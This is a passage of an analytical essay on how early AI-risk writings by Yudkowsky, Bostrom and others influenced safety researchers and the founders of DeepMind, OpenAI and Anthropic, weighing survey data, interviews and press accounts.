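Bostrom's works were among the strongest influences, but they introduced surprisingly few people. School and university classes, nearly all in philosophy, accounted for 4% of first exposures, and Bostrom's works accounted for less. Most of the people he influenced seem to have met these ideas elsewhere before reading him. That makes sense for a book as dense as *Superintelligence*, and a survey covering only first exposures would miss most of its influence.

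Open Philanthropy had left Tim Urban's blog, Wait But Why, off the list of 34, and only a few respondents described it as important. As an introduction, though, it did half as well as Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity. Some respondents came through Urban's posts on superintelligence and others through his post on choosing a career, which linked to 80,000 Hours.

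The ages give some support to Muehlhauser's 2012 plan to reach mathematically gifted students early. More than a quarter of respondents had encountered the ideas by 18. On average, they thought 16 would have been the best age for them personally. But they were glad to have heard of the ideas, and a teenager who found the material unpleasant would not have been in the survey.

Thirteen respondents mentioned without being asked that they had found two of these communities independently, for instance Bostrom's work and effective altruism. The true number is probably higher. Such people had at least one other way into the field.

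### People the survey missed

The survey's most obvious gap is people who were put off. Rose acknowledges that it mainly covered success stories. It included few people who had started toward longtermist work and given up, or who had looked at it and stayed away. An essay that attracted ten readers and repelled a hundred could therefore do very well on all four measures.

The shortage of early entrants is an equally serious problem for judging the early writings. Open Philanthropy wanted recent information, so it looked for people who had come to its advisers' attention since 2017. Rose thinks most of the influences people reported took place between 2015 and 2018. A researcher who read the Sequences in 2008 and was well established by 2016 would not usually have qualified, nor would someone who arrived equally early but did nothing that impressed the advisers. The survey is therefore good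 evidence that the early writings still influenced people after other routes had opened, but weak evidence about the years when there were hardly any other routes. Texts probably accounted for a larger share of the influence in those years, because there were so few organisations and programmes.

The way Open Philanthropy chose respondents could also have favoured certain answers. Open Philanthropy notes that some of the advisers worked for organisations on the list, and advisers naturally recommend people they have met. If staff at the Future of Humanity Institute suggested their own visitors and collaborators, the institute's score would rise, and Bostrom's might too. Respondents also knew that a major funder of their field would read their answers with their names attached, which gave them a reason to be kind about Open Philanthropy and the projects it funded, but less reason to exaggerate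 a book's influence on them.

Finally, the rankings are based on small numbers of people. The Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality and the Future of Humanity Institute came third, fourth and fifth among the top factors before weighting. Open Philanthropy says that fewer than 16 people listed each one, so a few different answers could have changed the order. Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scorers on each measure, to avoid damaging the reputation of organisations lower down, so outsiders cannot check how close the others came.

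### LessWrong's falling share of newcomers

The EA Surveys cover a longer period and far more people. Volunteers ran the first in 2014, and the research group Rethink Priorities has run the later ones. Anyone can take part, and each survey asks where people first heard of effective altruism. In *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, Hurford, Reese and colleagues report that LessWrong was the most common answer, given by 255 of 813 people (31%). Friends came second with 15%. Excluding people who chose "Other" or skipped the question, LessWrong's share was 39%.

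By 2019 the share was under 10%, and in 2024 it was still in single digits. In *EA Survey 2020*, Moss, Schmiess and Reinstein found that personal contacts had become the most common source, at 16%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 13%. Among people who joined in 2020, 15% came through a podcast, most often the one hosted by the writer Sam Harris.

Part of this fall may be due to how respondents were recruited. The organisers of the first survey advertised it on LessWrong but not on the websites of GiveWell, Giving What We Can or 80,000 Hours, and 288 of the 813 respondents arrived through the LessWrong link. Hurford and colleagues warned that this might have inflated LessWrong's share, though they also thought effective altruists might have underrated the site's influence. In 2022, fewer than 1% of respondents arrived through LessWrong. Recruitment can have a large effect on these shares. When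 Moss and colleagues excluded everyone who had reached the 2020 survey through 80,000 Hours, the share of people who had first heard of effective altruism from that organisation dropped from 13% to about 8%.

However, much of the fall was probably real. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own members at around the time of the first EA Survey, LessWrong was the second most common way they had heard of the movement, so its high place in 2014 was not just a result of how the EA Survey was advertised. In *EA Survey 2022*, Sleegers and Moss compared people who had joined in different years but answered the same survey, and found that more recent joiners were less likely to have come through LessWrong. This comparison would mislead only if recent arrivals from LessWrong had left the movement, or stopped answering surveys, unusually fast. Sleegers and Moss mention that possibility but have no data to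 rule it out.

The site's share could fall even if it introduced as many people as before. The 2019 sample was more than twice as large as the 2014 one, and the site's share of it represents about 205 people, compared with 255 in 2014. These totals are not far apart, given how differently the organisers found their respondents. They are consistent with the site continuing to introduce people to effective altruism while the movement grew mostly by other means. A commenter on the 2022 results offered another explanation, that any site does best in its early years because it reaches the most receptive readers first. Another pointed to Open Philanthropy's spending of at least $211 million on expanding the longtermist side of the movement, some of which paid for advertising by 80,000 Hours.

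The surveys also ask what helped people become more involved, and LessWrong's share has declined less on this question. In 2014, 39% of respondents said that it had helped them. The figure has been about 20% since 2017, which is well above the share who first heard of the movement there. Bostrom's books show a similar pattern in Open Philanthropy's results. Yudkowsky's fiction still brings in a few people. In the 2022 survey, HPMOR was the book respondents most often named as their introduction after Singer's books and *Doing Good Better*, a guide to effective altruism by the philosopher William MacAskill.

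In Open Philanthropy's survey, a somewhat larger share of respondents had come through LessWrong and HPMOR than in the EA Survey of the same year. Open Philanthropy describes this as a quick comparison of two charts. If the difference is real, these sources were more common among people whom the funder and its advisers considered especially promising than in the movement at large. This may be because the texts attracted unusually able people, or because the advisers worked in fields where such texts were popular.

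The EA Surveys are limited as evidence about AI safety because their questions are about effective altruism. In 2014, 579 of the 813 respondents supported work on poverty and 332 supported work on AI risk. Someone who read the Sequences in 2008, began to worry about AI, and heard of effective altruism from a friend five years later would be counted as recruited by the friend. The surveys can therefore undercount people who found the early writings before they found effective altruism.

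These surveys also provide little information about the newest safety researchers. About a quarter of the movement's most recent joiners in 2024 had first heard of effective altruism through 80,000 Hours. But students who now enter AI safety through a university course or a programme such as MATS may never join the movement, and so would have no reason to fill in its survey.

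## How safety researchers describe their own entry

The surveys show how often people credit the early writings, but not how blog readers became professional researchers. They also missed most technical researchers established by 2016. First-hand accounts help fill both gaps. Of eleven safety researchers interviewed in the early 2020s about their careers, seven credited something written before 2016, and six of those seven also went through a workshop, fellowship or internship.

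### Whom to count

People who search for books that changed lives tend to find them, because someone who gave up biology after reading *Superintelligence* has a better story to tell than someone who gradually moved over from statistics. A fairer method is to choose a list of researchers before looking at their stories, so that those with no link to the early writings are counted too.

The first column of the table below follows this method. It covers the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané) and the people who ran OpenAI's main safety or alignment teams. Amodei ran the safety team in its early years, according to *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo's history of alignment work at the AI companies. In *AMA*, a 2021 question-and-answer session for forum readers, Christiano recalled that Geoffrey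 Irving's departure had left him managing the alignment team, which Jan Leike ran after him. Leike later led the company's "superalignment" team with its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, according to TIME's *Jan Leike* (2024). The list has nine people, since some belong to both groups. It leaves out heads of safety teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, such as Rohin Shah, Neel Nanda and Evan Hubinger, so it doesn't represent those companies.

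The second column covers the eleven interviewees, who were not chosen by a fixed rule. The interviewer warned that they were not a random sample and that successful people were over-represented. All knew at least something about effective altruism or the rationalists, and most were active in one or the other. The column therefore probably overstates how common early readers are among safety researchers.

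| What the person credits | Authors and team heads | Interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| An early text, with nothing before it pointing toward AI risk | 0 | 4 (Bajgar, Kumar, Shovelain, Turner) |
| An early text or LessWrong, along with other influences | 1 (Christiano) | 3 (Casper, Emmons, Saunders) |
| A person or organisation | 0 | 3 (Gates, Hendrycks, Perez) |
| Study or research, with no text or person named as the cause | 1 (Leike) | 1 (Wentworth) |
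| Not classified | 7 (Amodei, Irving, Mané, Olah, Schulman, Steinhardt, Sutskever) | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **11** |

A text counts as early if it came out before 2016, even if the researcher read it later. Forum discussions and fiction count as texts. Taking part in LessWrong counts as an influence if the researcher mentions it when describing how they got into AI safety.

Seven of the nine authors and team heads are unclassified, so too few are classified to give a percentage for the first column. One of the seven is Amodei, whose account is in the next section with those of other founders. For the other six, the table has no first-hand account of what first interested them in AI risk. They may well have given one somewhere, but leaving them unclassified is safer than guessing from their careers. Steinhardt, for example, was debating with Yudkowsky by 2013, but that doesn't show that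 Yudkowsky's writing first interested him in the subject.

The interviewees are easier to sort, though some placements are arguable. John Wentworth knew about the rationalists and AI safety at university, but they were not his main focus. He worked as a data scientist for five years and became interested in the nature of agency (what makes something an agent with goals), at first without connecting it to AI. In 2018 he left his job at a start-up, and MIRI happened to publish a series of posts that closely resembled some of his own research. Giving more weight to his student reading would put the count at eight early readers out of eleven, while counting only the top row would put it at four.

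Even four of eleven interviewees is a higher proportion than in Open Philanthropy's survey, where at most about a quarter of respondents put a text among their top four factors. But the survey respondents were comparing books with parents and schools, while the interviewees were explaining how they entered one small field, and something they had read was a natural place to start.

The interviews agree with the survey's finding that Bostrom influenced many people but introduced few to the subject. Three of the eleven interviewees said *Superintelligence* was especially important in their decision to work on AI safety, but all three had already encountered related ideas. Alex Turner had read HPMOR, Stephen Casper had been interested in effective altruism since high school, and Scott Emmons had taken an ethics course and read Peter Singer. The book persuaded Casper to move from biology to statistics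 and machine learning, and helped turn Emmons's general interest in research toward AI safety. Three people is a very small sample, but the interviews and the large survey are more convincing together than either would be alone.

### Three readers

Ramana Kumar's career is close to what Muehlhauser hoped for when he planned MIRI's recruiting in 2012. Kumar read the Sequences when LessWrong was new, and they introduced him to existential risk and AI alignment. He was doing a doctorate outside AI research, though with some links to it, on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that software does what it should. While looking for a way into alignment, he applied to a MIRI workshop, where he met many people he would later work with. The Future of Life Institute funded a project he did with one of them, Benya Fallenstein. DeepMind was setting up its safety team at about this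 time and already knew of Kumar, who joined in its second round of hiring.

Kumar got the idea from the Sequences, but he also needed a workshop, a collaborator, a grant and an employer. MIRI supplied the workshop, and the grant came from an institute that early advocates of work on AI risk had helped to found. If these organisations had not existed, the same essays might have left him worried about AI risk but still working as a verification researcher.

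Ondrej Bajgar's route was less direct. As a mathematics student he read Tim Urban's posts on superintelligence, which convinced him that AI would be enormously important, so he taught himself machine learning, though not safety in particular. He then took a job at IBM Watson working on systems that understand text. At the big AI conferences he attended for work, he gradually became worried that the field was moving quickly while few people paid attention to the long-term effects. He then joined a research programme at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and two years later he began a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford.

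Bajgar is in the top row of the table because Urban's posts came first. The posts were meant as a warning, but they led him to start building AI, and only the conferences turned him toward making it safe. If the table were coded by what made people choose safety work, he would be in a different row.

Ngo is not in the table because he never headed one of the listed safety teams. He told the physicist Steve Hsu that he became interested in AI in high school, while reading about it on LessWrong and similar sites. He studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and machine learning at Cambridge, then worked at DeepMind as a research engineer, partly with Leike. There he found that people were more confused than he had expected about what "artificial general intelligence" meant and what the arguments about existential risk rested on. He left to begin a doctorate in the philosophy of machine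 learning. About a year later he moved to OpenAI as its in-house futurist, after Sam Altman contacted him on Facebook.

Ngo mentions LessWrong only briefly in this story, which is mostly about his later dissatisfaction. He had met the arguments as a teenager, and as a professional he thought they needed more work. His choice of work at Cambridge depended at least as much on gaps in the arguments as on their strengths, though people who credit the ideas can point out that the subject held his interest for years.

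### Paul Christiano

Christiano is the hardest person in the table to classify, though his early career is well documented. According to *What just happened?*, he was active on LessWrong from 2010 and had done significant alignment research by 2013, including several papers on agent foundations, MIRI's mathematical research on ideal reasoners. In May 2015, Open Philanthropy's *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) recorded a conversation in which he advised the funder on AI risk. Introducing him on a podcast, the AI researcher Daniel Filan (2021) said that he completed his doctorate in learning theory in 2017 and then joined OpenAI.

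Christiano described how he began when someone asked for advice for junior researchers. As an undergraduate, he had tried to prove very small theorems that slightly advanced theoretical computer science. He thought this was the right way to start, because newcomers can get help more easily once they have made some progress alone. He approached alignment in a similar way, although few mentors were available at the time. About a year before what he considers his first major attempt at a contribution, he wrote up a side-observation from theoretical computer science because he thought it might amuse LessWrong readers. He said he was not proud of it and wasn't sure whether it had done much to put him in touch with people.

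Christiano was writing for LessWrong before he made a serious attempt at alignment research, so he is in the second row and not with Leike in the fourth. But he did not name an essay that convinced him, and he took his way of working from theoretical computer science. LessWrong gave him readers who cared about alignment, and may also have led him to the subject. He would probably have become a good theorist without LessWrong, but his answer doesn't show whether he would have worked on AI.

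He also thought he had started out confused. Relative to that starting point, he was most proud of his blog post on approval-directed agents, AI systems that choose the actions a human overseer would approve of instead of pursuing a goal of their own. He believed the post had set him and many others on a much better path. By 2021 he thought he could explain Yudkowsky's view of alignment about as well as anyone outside MIRI, though he had moved away from some of the early ideas.

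### Coming by another route

The interview *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) also describes no single dramatic turning point in Leike's career. He studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg, then did a doctorate in machine learning under Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University. He spent about six months at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining DeepMind, whose technical safety team was so small that all three of the company's founders interviewed him.

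Leike explained each move by the kind of research he wanted to do, but did not explain why he had chosen AI safety. He went to the Future of Humanity Institute to do theory, which had been most of his doctoral work, and left when he decided that experiments were more valuable and had been neglected. Hutter, Leike's doctoral supervisor, had earlier supervised Shane Legg's thesis on machine superintelligence, and Bostrom ran the institute where Leike did his postdoctoral work. Leike therefore spent years among people who took very powerful AI seriously, whether or not he had read much of LessWrong.

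When Robert Wiblin asked what might go wrong with AI, Leike gave the central argument of the early writings, about a powerful system with a badly specified goal, and called it the "classical" scenario. He could have read the argument in Bostrom, or heard it from a supervisor, a colleague or a visiting speaker without learning or remembering who first wrote it down.

Leike didn't think safety researchers needed separate training. He told Wiblin and Harris that AI and AI safety are not two different things, because researchers approach both with the same tools. He worried that newcomers were rushing into safety before they had learned to do research. Someone who takes this advice enters the field by picking a topic late in a machine learning doctorate, perhaps because of a supervisor, a job opening or an interesting paper.

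A suggestion from a friend or adviser can be enough to start someone off. In Dan Hendrycks's first year at university, Bastian Stern, who later worked at Open Philanthropy, suggested that he go into AI, and Hendrycks chose it over a career in quantitative trading. A book had also changed his life, but it wasn't about AI. In high school he read Shelly Kagan's *The Limits of Morality*, a philosophy book about how much morality can demand of us, and he had worked exceptionally hard ever since. If Stern got his idea from an early text on AI risk, that text was partly responsible for Hendrycks's choice, though Hendrycks might have no way of knowing it.

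Ethan Perez had a strong mathematical background from school competitions and was looking for a useful way to apply his computer science degree. The organisation 80,000 Hours recommended machine learning research, and he tried a project, enjoyed it and began a doctorate. He moved toward safety during the doctorate, particularly after reading *AI Safety via Debate*, a 2018 paper by Irving, Christiano and Amodei. The paper proposed having two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge could assess answers too difficult to check alone.

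All three people who wrote that paper are in the table's first column, and one had been writing for LessWrong since 2010. Perez's story therefore shows how technical work can recruit people years later. Muehlhauser had expected the interesting problems to attract mathematicians, and in this case they attracted a machine learning student. The table lists Perez under "a person or organisation" because 80,000 Hours came first, but the paper seems to have done more to make him a safety researcher.

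A few people say they worked out the danger for themselves. *Diary of a doomer* is a memoir by someone who began a master's degree in deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013, half expecting the experts to have good reasons not to worry about AI. The writer had noticed that competition makes people spend money on status symbols instead of saving lives, and thought it could also make them gradually replace themselves with AI. The writer knew that people in "some obscure corners of the internet" were making similar arguments and thought they were pretty good, but was never quite convinced that superintelligent systems would necessarily want to take over, and worried more that people would build such systems through recklessness or negligence. In this case, the early writings supported a concern that already had another basis.

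### The years between reading and working

Several of these people read about AI risk long before they worked on it. Justin Shovelain was reading Yudkowsky and others on the SL4 mailing list around 2003. He chose his university courses with existential risk in mind and started a doctorate, but left it after joining the Singularity Institute's fellows programme. Kumar read the Sequences around 2009 but got his grant no earlier than 2015. Christiano spent about seven years on LessWrong and in academia before he joined OpenAI.

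Turner entered the field much faster. He read HPMOR in 2016, while doing a doctorate in AI, and the following year he read *Superintelligence*, which convinced him that safety was a big problem. He then studied the mathematics in MIRI's research guide, made a point of getting to know safety researchers, and in 2018 won an internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. His earlier doctoral work had nothing to do with safety, so he changed his topic and supervisor.

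Part of the difference is that Turner already had the right training, while Shovelain was still choosing his courses. But Turner also had more places to go than a reader in 2009, because by 2018 there were internships and the companies had safety teams. Readers of the same book could become researchers more quickly once other people had created places for them to work.

Of the seven interviewees who credited an early text, all but Emmons also mentioned a programme or workshop. Kumar, Shovelain and William Saunders went to MIRI or its predecessor, Turner and Casper to CHAI, and Bajgar to the Future of Humanity Institute. Saunders read a lot of rationalist and effective altruist material at university, then spent a year and a half at Google improving his machine learning skills. He did not work directly on safety until he joined MIRI's summer programme and interned at the Future of Humanity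 Institute.

This pattern fits Asya's guess that readers often do nothing until they meet other people who are considering the same change. It doesn't prove the guess, because programmes choose applicants who are already keen, and some of these six might have found another way in. Not everyone had read the early writings before arriving at a programme. Vael Gates was studying neuroscience at Berkeley when an interest in computational models of thinking led them to CHAI, which introduced them to AI safety, effective altruism and the rationalists. Gates later combined AI safety with social science and field-building, and prefers not to be called an AI safety researcher.

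The delay also makes it hard to identify a single cause of a career. A reader has to hear of a problem, come to believe in it, decide to work on it and find someone who will pay for the work. Bajgar heard of the problem through Urban's posts and came to believe in it largely through conferences. A researcher asked how they first heard of the problem will probably name a text or a friend, but is more likely to mention a team, a project or a manager when asked why they took the job.

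### What people remember and what they choose to tell

People often misremember events from a decade earlier. According to the interviewer's summary, Kumar was reading LessWrong as it was getting started in 2008, but the site opened in 2009. Kumar may have started on Overcoming Bias, or he or the interviewer may have got the year wrong. The mistake hardly matters for the table, but it was easy to catch only because the site's launch date is on record, and there is no similar record for checking whether an essay changed someone's mind.

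Ngo provides a better example. While writing *What just happened?*, he went back to an old forum post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies and was horrified to be reminded that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, but he had to reconstruct that motive, since the site had recorded only his vote. Researchers who describe how they entered the field usually have to reconstruct their motives without even that kind of record.

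Later success affects which memories seem important. A well-known alignment researcher can look back at one blog post among hundreds and see the beginning of a career. If the same person had become an economist, they might have forgotten the post. This makes Christiano's uncertainty about his early LessWrong post valuable, since he could easily have presented it as the start of his career.

People also have reasons to emphasise or hide a connection with the early writings. Someone speaking to effective altruists or on LessWrong can gain respect by having read the Sequences early. In academic machine learning, the same history could be embarrassing. Ngo told Hsu that when he worked in England, just talking about artificial general intelligence struck many people in the field as ungrounded. In 2018, Leike was speaking to an audience interested in effective altruism but also representing a company,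 and he criticised people on one side of the public debate as very alarmist. A researcher's silence about LessWrong is therefore weak evidence that it had no influence, though none of this shows that Ngo or Leike left anything out.

Formal biographies create a different bias. Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, introduced Leike by his four years at DeepMind and his move to OpenAI in early 2021. MATS's *Jan Leike* covers his career from his doctorate to Anthropic, where he co-leads the Alignment Science team. On his own website, Christiano listed his doctorate and the organisations he had worked for. Such biographies are meant to show that someone is qualified, so they usually leave out what the person read as a teenager. Anyone who classified researchers from these pages alone would conclude that nearly all of them came through ordinary technical training. This may partly explain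 Leike's place in the table, since even his long interview was mainly career advice.

Origin stories are better evidence of how texts can influence people than of how often they do. Judging by Kumar's story, the Sequences very likely introduced at least one future DeepMind researcher to alignment. The later steps in his story (a workshop, a joint project, a grant) involved other people who could contradict him. Bajgar's story shows that a warning about AI can first make someone want to learn how to build it. But collections of such stories can't show what proportion of readers changed careers, because they leave out the readers who didn't.

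*How I failed to form views on AI safety* is a rare account by one of those readers. She was a data scientist who helped organise effective altruism in Finland in her free time, so she had relevant skills and friends who cared about the subject. She struggled to understand why others were so worried and set out to form an opinion. She worked through various arguments and introductory materials but did not arrive at a coherent view. She would not appear in a survey of promising researchers or in interviews about how people entered the field, though she had engaged with the arguments more seriously than many people who accepted them.

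## How founders, funders and policy staff came to the subject

A few readers who start AI companies or give away fortunes might affect the field more than hundreds of other readers. The early writers had a documented part in the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI, partly by making introductions, and one of their books brought a future founder of Anthropic into AI. Among the large funders, Jaan Tallinn came to AI risk by reading Yudkowsky, while Holden Karnofsky knew the arguments for years before he put much money behind them. Several well-known policy specialists came to the subject through effective altruism groups, Oxford research institutes or ordinary policy careers.

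### Counting the founders

DeepMind had three founders. OpenAI had eleven, counting the nine founding members it announced in December 2015 and its co-chairs, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Lists of Anthropic's founders usually have seven names. Ben Mann, an early staff member whom interviewers introduce as a co-founder, brings the total to eight.

| What is known | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
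| Credits an early text or its author with a major decision | 0 | 1 (Altman) | 1 (Mann) |
| Had contact with the texts or their authors | 3 (Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman) | 1 (Musk) | 1 (Dario Amodei) |
| Describes, or is known for, a different route | 0 | 2 (Brockman, Sutskever) | 2 (Clark, Kaplan) |
| Not classified | 0 | 7 (Blackwell, Cheung, Karpathy, Kingma, Schulman, Vagata, Zaremba) | 4 (Daniela Amodei, Brown, McCandlish, Olah) |
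| **Total** | **3** | **11** | **8** |

Contact means that the founder had read the early writings, or knew or had debated their authors, before the company began. Seven of the 22 founders had such contact, four came to the subject another way, and the other 11 are unclassified. If all 11 had read *Superintelligence* before their companies began, the number with contact would be 18, so the table can't be used to calculate a reliable percentage. Contact also doesn't show that the writings were what first interested a founder in the subject. Three of the seven, Legg, Musk and Dario Amodei, took their first known interest in powerful AI, or in its dangers, from something else.

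Those who came to AI safety by routes other than the early risk writings had little in common. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's first chief technology officer, traces his interest to Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think. Jack Clark was a technology reporter who covered AI. Jared Kaplan, a physicist and an old friend of Dario Amodei, has said that he got bored with physics and wanted to spend more time with his friends.

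Ilya Sutskever was already famous for his work on AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in images far better than earlier ones, and Sam Altman kept hearing his name while looking for partners. Dyos (2025) reports in *Sam Altman says he 'stalked' his OpenAI cofounder* that Altman followed Sutskever around a conference, caught him in a hallway, and arranged a dinner where they began to plan OpenAI. This account explains how Sutskever came to OpenAI, but not what first interested him in AI risk.

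### DeepMind and the introduction to Thiel

Shane Legg was a software engineer when he read *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would match human intelligence within a few decades. Legg told TIME that he then put the chance of human-level AI by 2028 at 50%, and that he has never changed that estimate. He took the possibility seriously enough to go back to university, and in 2003 began a doctorate in AI in Switzerland.

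Kurzweil mostly looked forward to such machines, so his book isn't one of the early warnings. But he, Yudkowsky and Thiel had helped start an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, where people who enjoyed his work could easily meet others who were frightened by what he predicted. According to *What just happened?*, Legg was an early LessWrong user who gave talks warning about the risks before he founded DeepMind. In a 2011 interview on the site, when the company was a year old, he called AI the "no.1 risk for this century". A Business Insider article later repeated the remark, which LessWrong readers shared in *LessWrong and AI risk mentioned in a Business Insider*.

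In 2009 Legg was a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, where he met the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis. They planned a company that would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do practically anything a human mind can. Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, joined them, and in 2010 they needed money.

Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, according to millicosm's review in *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes the meeting with Thiel, at a cocktail party in his San Francisco town house. Hassabis had once been the second-best chess player in the world under 14, and he knew that Thiel loved the game. He told the reporters that he had spent a year preparing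 for the meeting and planned to start the conversation with chess. Thiel and his venture capital firm soon agreed to invest £1.4 million, about $2.25 million at the time, and became DeepMind's first major investors.

Reporters, a biographer and critics of Yudkowsky agree that he introduced Hassabis to Thiel, and this is probably the best-documented thing that any early writer did for an AI company. But he gave Hassabis only a contact. Hassabis already had a plan and two co-founders, and if he prepared for a year, he had picked Thiel out long before the party. Yudkowsky's writing is more likely to have influenced Legg, who commented on it. But Legg had been working toward AGI since 2003, three years before Yudkowsky began the Sequences, so the early writings can hardly have given him that ambition, though they may have affected how worried he was.

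DeepMind's founders took the risks of AI seriously. Metz and colleagues write that the founders believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. Suleyman told the reporters that he saw no contradiction in this, because the goal was to reduce the dangers without giving up the benefits. When Google and Facebook both tried to buy DeepMind, the founders asked for a ban on military use and for an independent board of technologists and ethicists to oversee any AGI. Facebook offered more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. If they had talked about safety only to impress investors, they would probably have taken Facebook's offer.

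Legg also passed the worry on to people who may never have read LessWrong. He told TIME that he talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, to see how they would react, since many people found the idea "completely bonkers". Lila Ibrahim, who became DeepMind's chief operating officer, told the magazine that their conversations made her worry about her children's future. By 2023 Legg had started an internal group for staff interested in AGI, with about 600 members, roughly a quarter of the company. However, Legg, the founder with the closest ties to LessWrong, did not run DeepMind. Richard Ngo, who joined in 2018, recalls in *What just happened?* that by then Hassabis held almost all the executive power and Legg seemed somewhat sidelined.

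### OpenAI: Musk's quarrel and Altman's remark

Elon Musk learned of the danger from Hassabis. They met about two years after the party, at a conference that Thiel's investment fund organised, and later had lunch in the cafeteria at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Metz and colleagues report that Musk said he wanted to settle Mars so that humanity could escape disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people there. Musk had never considered this and was speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

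*Superintelligence* came out two years later. In August 2014 Musk wrote on Twitter that the book was worth reading and that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. *Neuron Makers*, a history of the field, suggests that he had already said similar things in interviews, almost in passing, and that Bostrom gave him a structure and vocabulary for his unease. That seems plausible, though it is a guess about Musk's state of mind. He certainly knew about the subject before the book, but the book may have made it easier for him to speak about it in public, and he could reach tens of millions of people who would never read Bostrom.

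By the summer of 2015 Musk had fallen out with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive. At Musk's birthday party in July the two argued late into the night about whether machines would replace people. Page said the best kind of intelligence should win, and called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans. Google owned DeepMind by then, and Musk no longer had any say in it. A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers at a hotel in Silicon Valley, and by the end of the year they had founded OpenAI.

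In a February 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as the best thing he had seen on the topic. Emails made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show how this fear led him to start a company. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory that would treat safety as a basic requirement. Neither email refers to a book. The early writers had spread the idea that AI could be catastrophic, but neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky had argued that a good person should therefore build it before Google does.

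Altman made his best-known statement about Yudkowsky in a post on 3 February 2023, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduces in full. Yudkowsky had publicly criticized him in December 2022 over the danger to humanity. Altman wrote that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when AGI was far outside mainstream opinion, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. In a second post, he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

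Altman meant the post as a taunt and knew that nothing could annoy Yudkowsky more, but its claim about DeepMind's funding is true. His memory of how unpopular AGI was also fits a Bloomberg interview, quoted by Dyos, in which he said that people in 2014 were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort. In that climate, a writer who had spent a decade treating AGI as a serious possibility might well have influenced a young investor.

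Altman did not explain what he meant by "critical in the decision." He might mean that he or his co-founders read Yudkowsky and were persuaded. But Musk helped to found OpenAI largely because Google had DeepMind, and DeepMind got its first big investment through an introduction by Yudkowsky. Musk had also met Hassabis at an event held by Thiel's fund. Yudkowsky could therefore have been critical to OpenAI even if none of its founders had read his work. This makes the remark poor evidence for the influence of the Sequences, though it is good evidence that Yudkowsky mattered.

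### Anthropic

Dario Amodei's interest in AI also seems to have begun with Kurzweil. His sister Daniela, who co-founded Anthropic with him, remembers him becoming interested at college after he read *The Singularity Is Near*, according to a profile shared on Readwise. In that book Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a merger of humans and machines by 2045. Amodei studied physics and then the brain before going into AI.

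Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* gives a more personal motive. Amodei's father died of a disease that soon became much more treatable, so slightly faster scientific progress might have saved him. Jade Wang, who dated Amodei in the early 2010s, says the loss has shaped his path ever since. On this account, he wanted to speed up research that saves lives, and only later decided that AI was the way to do it. Someone with that history is unlikely to conclude that the world should simply stop building AI.

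By October 2013 Amodei knew MIRI's ideas well enough to argue with Yudkowsky about them for hours. Karnofsky had called the meeting because he, Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt kept telling one another that they couldn't believe what MIRI was doing. In the transcript that Open Philanthropy published, Amodei imagines that Google has built a system that sees as well as a person, which he expected within ten or twenty years. The system uses statistical learning, so nobody can tell exactly how it works. He asks whether Yudkowsky would be comfortable using it as part of a safe AI, or whether it would already be dangerous.

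Yudkowsky answered that he would be basically happy with the system, provided it only described the world and did not choose actions or rewrite itself. He was much more nervous about a program that had evolved through trial and error until nobody knew what was going on inside it. Amodei thought Google would avoid such a design anyway, for ordinary engineering reasons. According to MIRI's summary, he and Steinhardt also believed a question-answering AI was fairly plausible and that people could examine its internal state without too much trouble. Yudkowsky expected a program's workings to be opaque at first and become only partly clear later.

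Amodei spent time on MIRI's questions and rejected many of its answers, and three years later he was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Arguing against the early writers may have helped him work out his own approach. The transcript can't show whether he would have become interested in safety without them.

In *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), a podcast interview transcript, Ben Mann says he grew up on science fiction about civilisations spread across many galaxies, so the idea of thinking machines never seemed strange to him. When he read *Superintelligence* in about 2016, the problem "really became real" for him. He was struck by Bostrom's account of how hard it would be to make an AI understand human values at all. He says he immediately decided he had to join OpenAI, and did.

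No other founder in the table connects a particular book to a particular career decision as directly as Mann does, and Lenny's Newsletter, which ran the interview, lists *Superintelligence* among the books he recommends. But he knew about OpenAI, then a tiny laboratory that few people had heard of, only because his friend knew Brockman. Someone who finished the same book in 2014 could not have joined OpenAI, because it did not exist yet. Mann went on to help build GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

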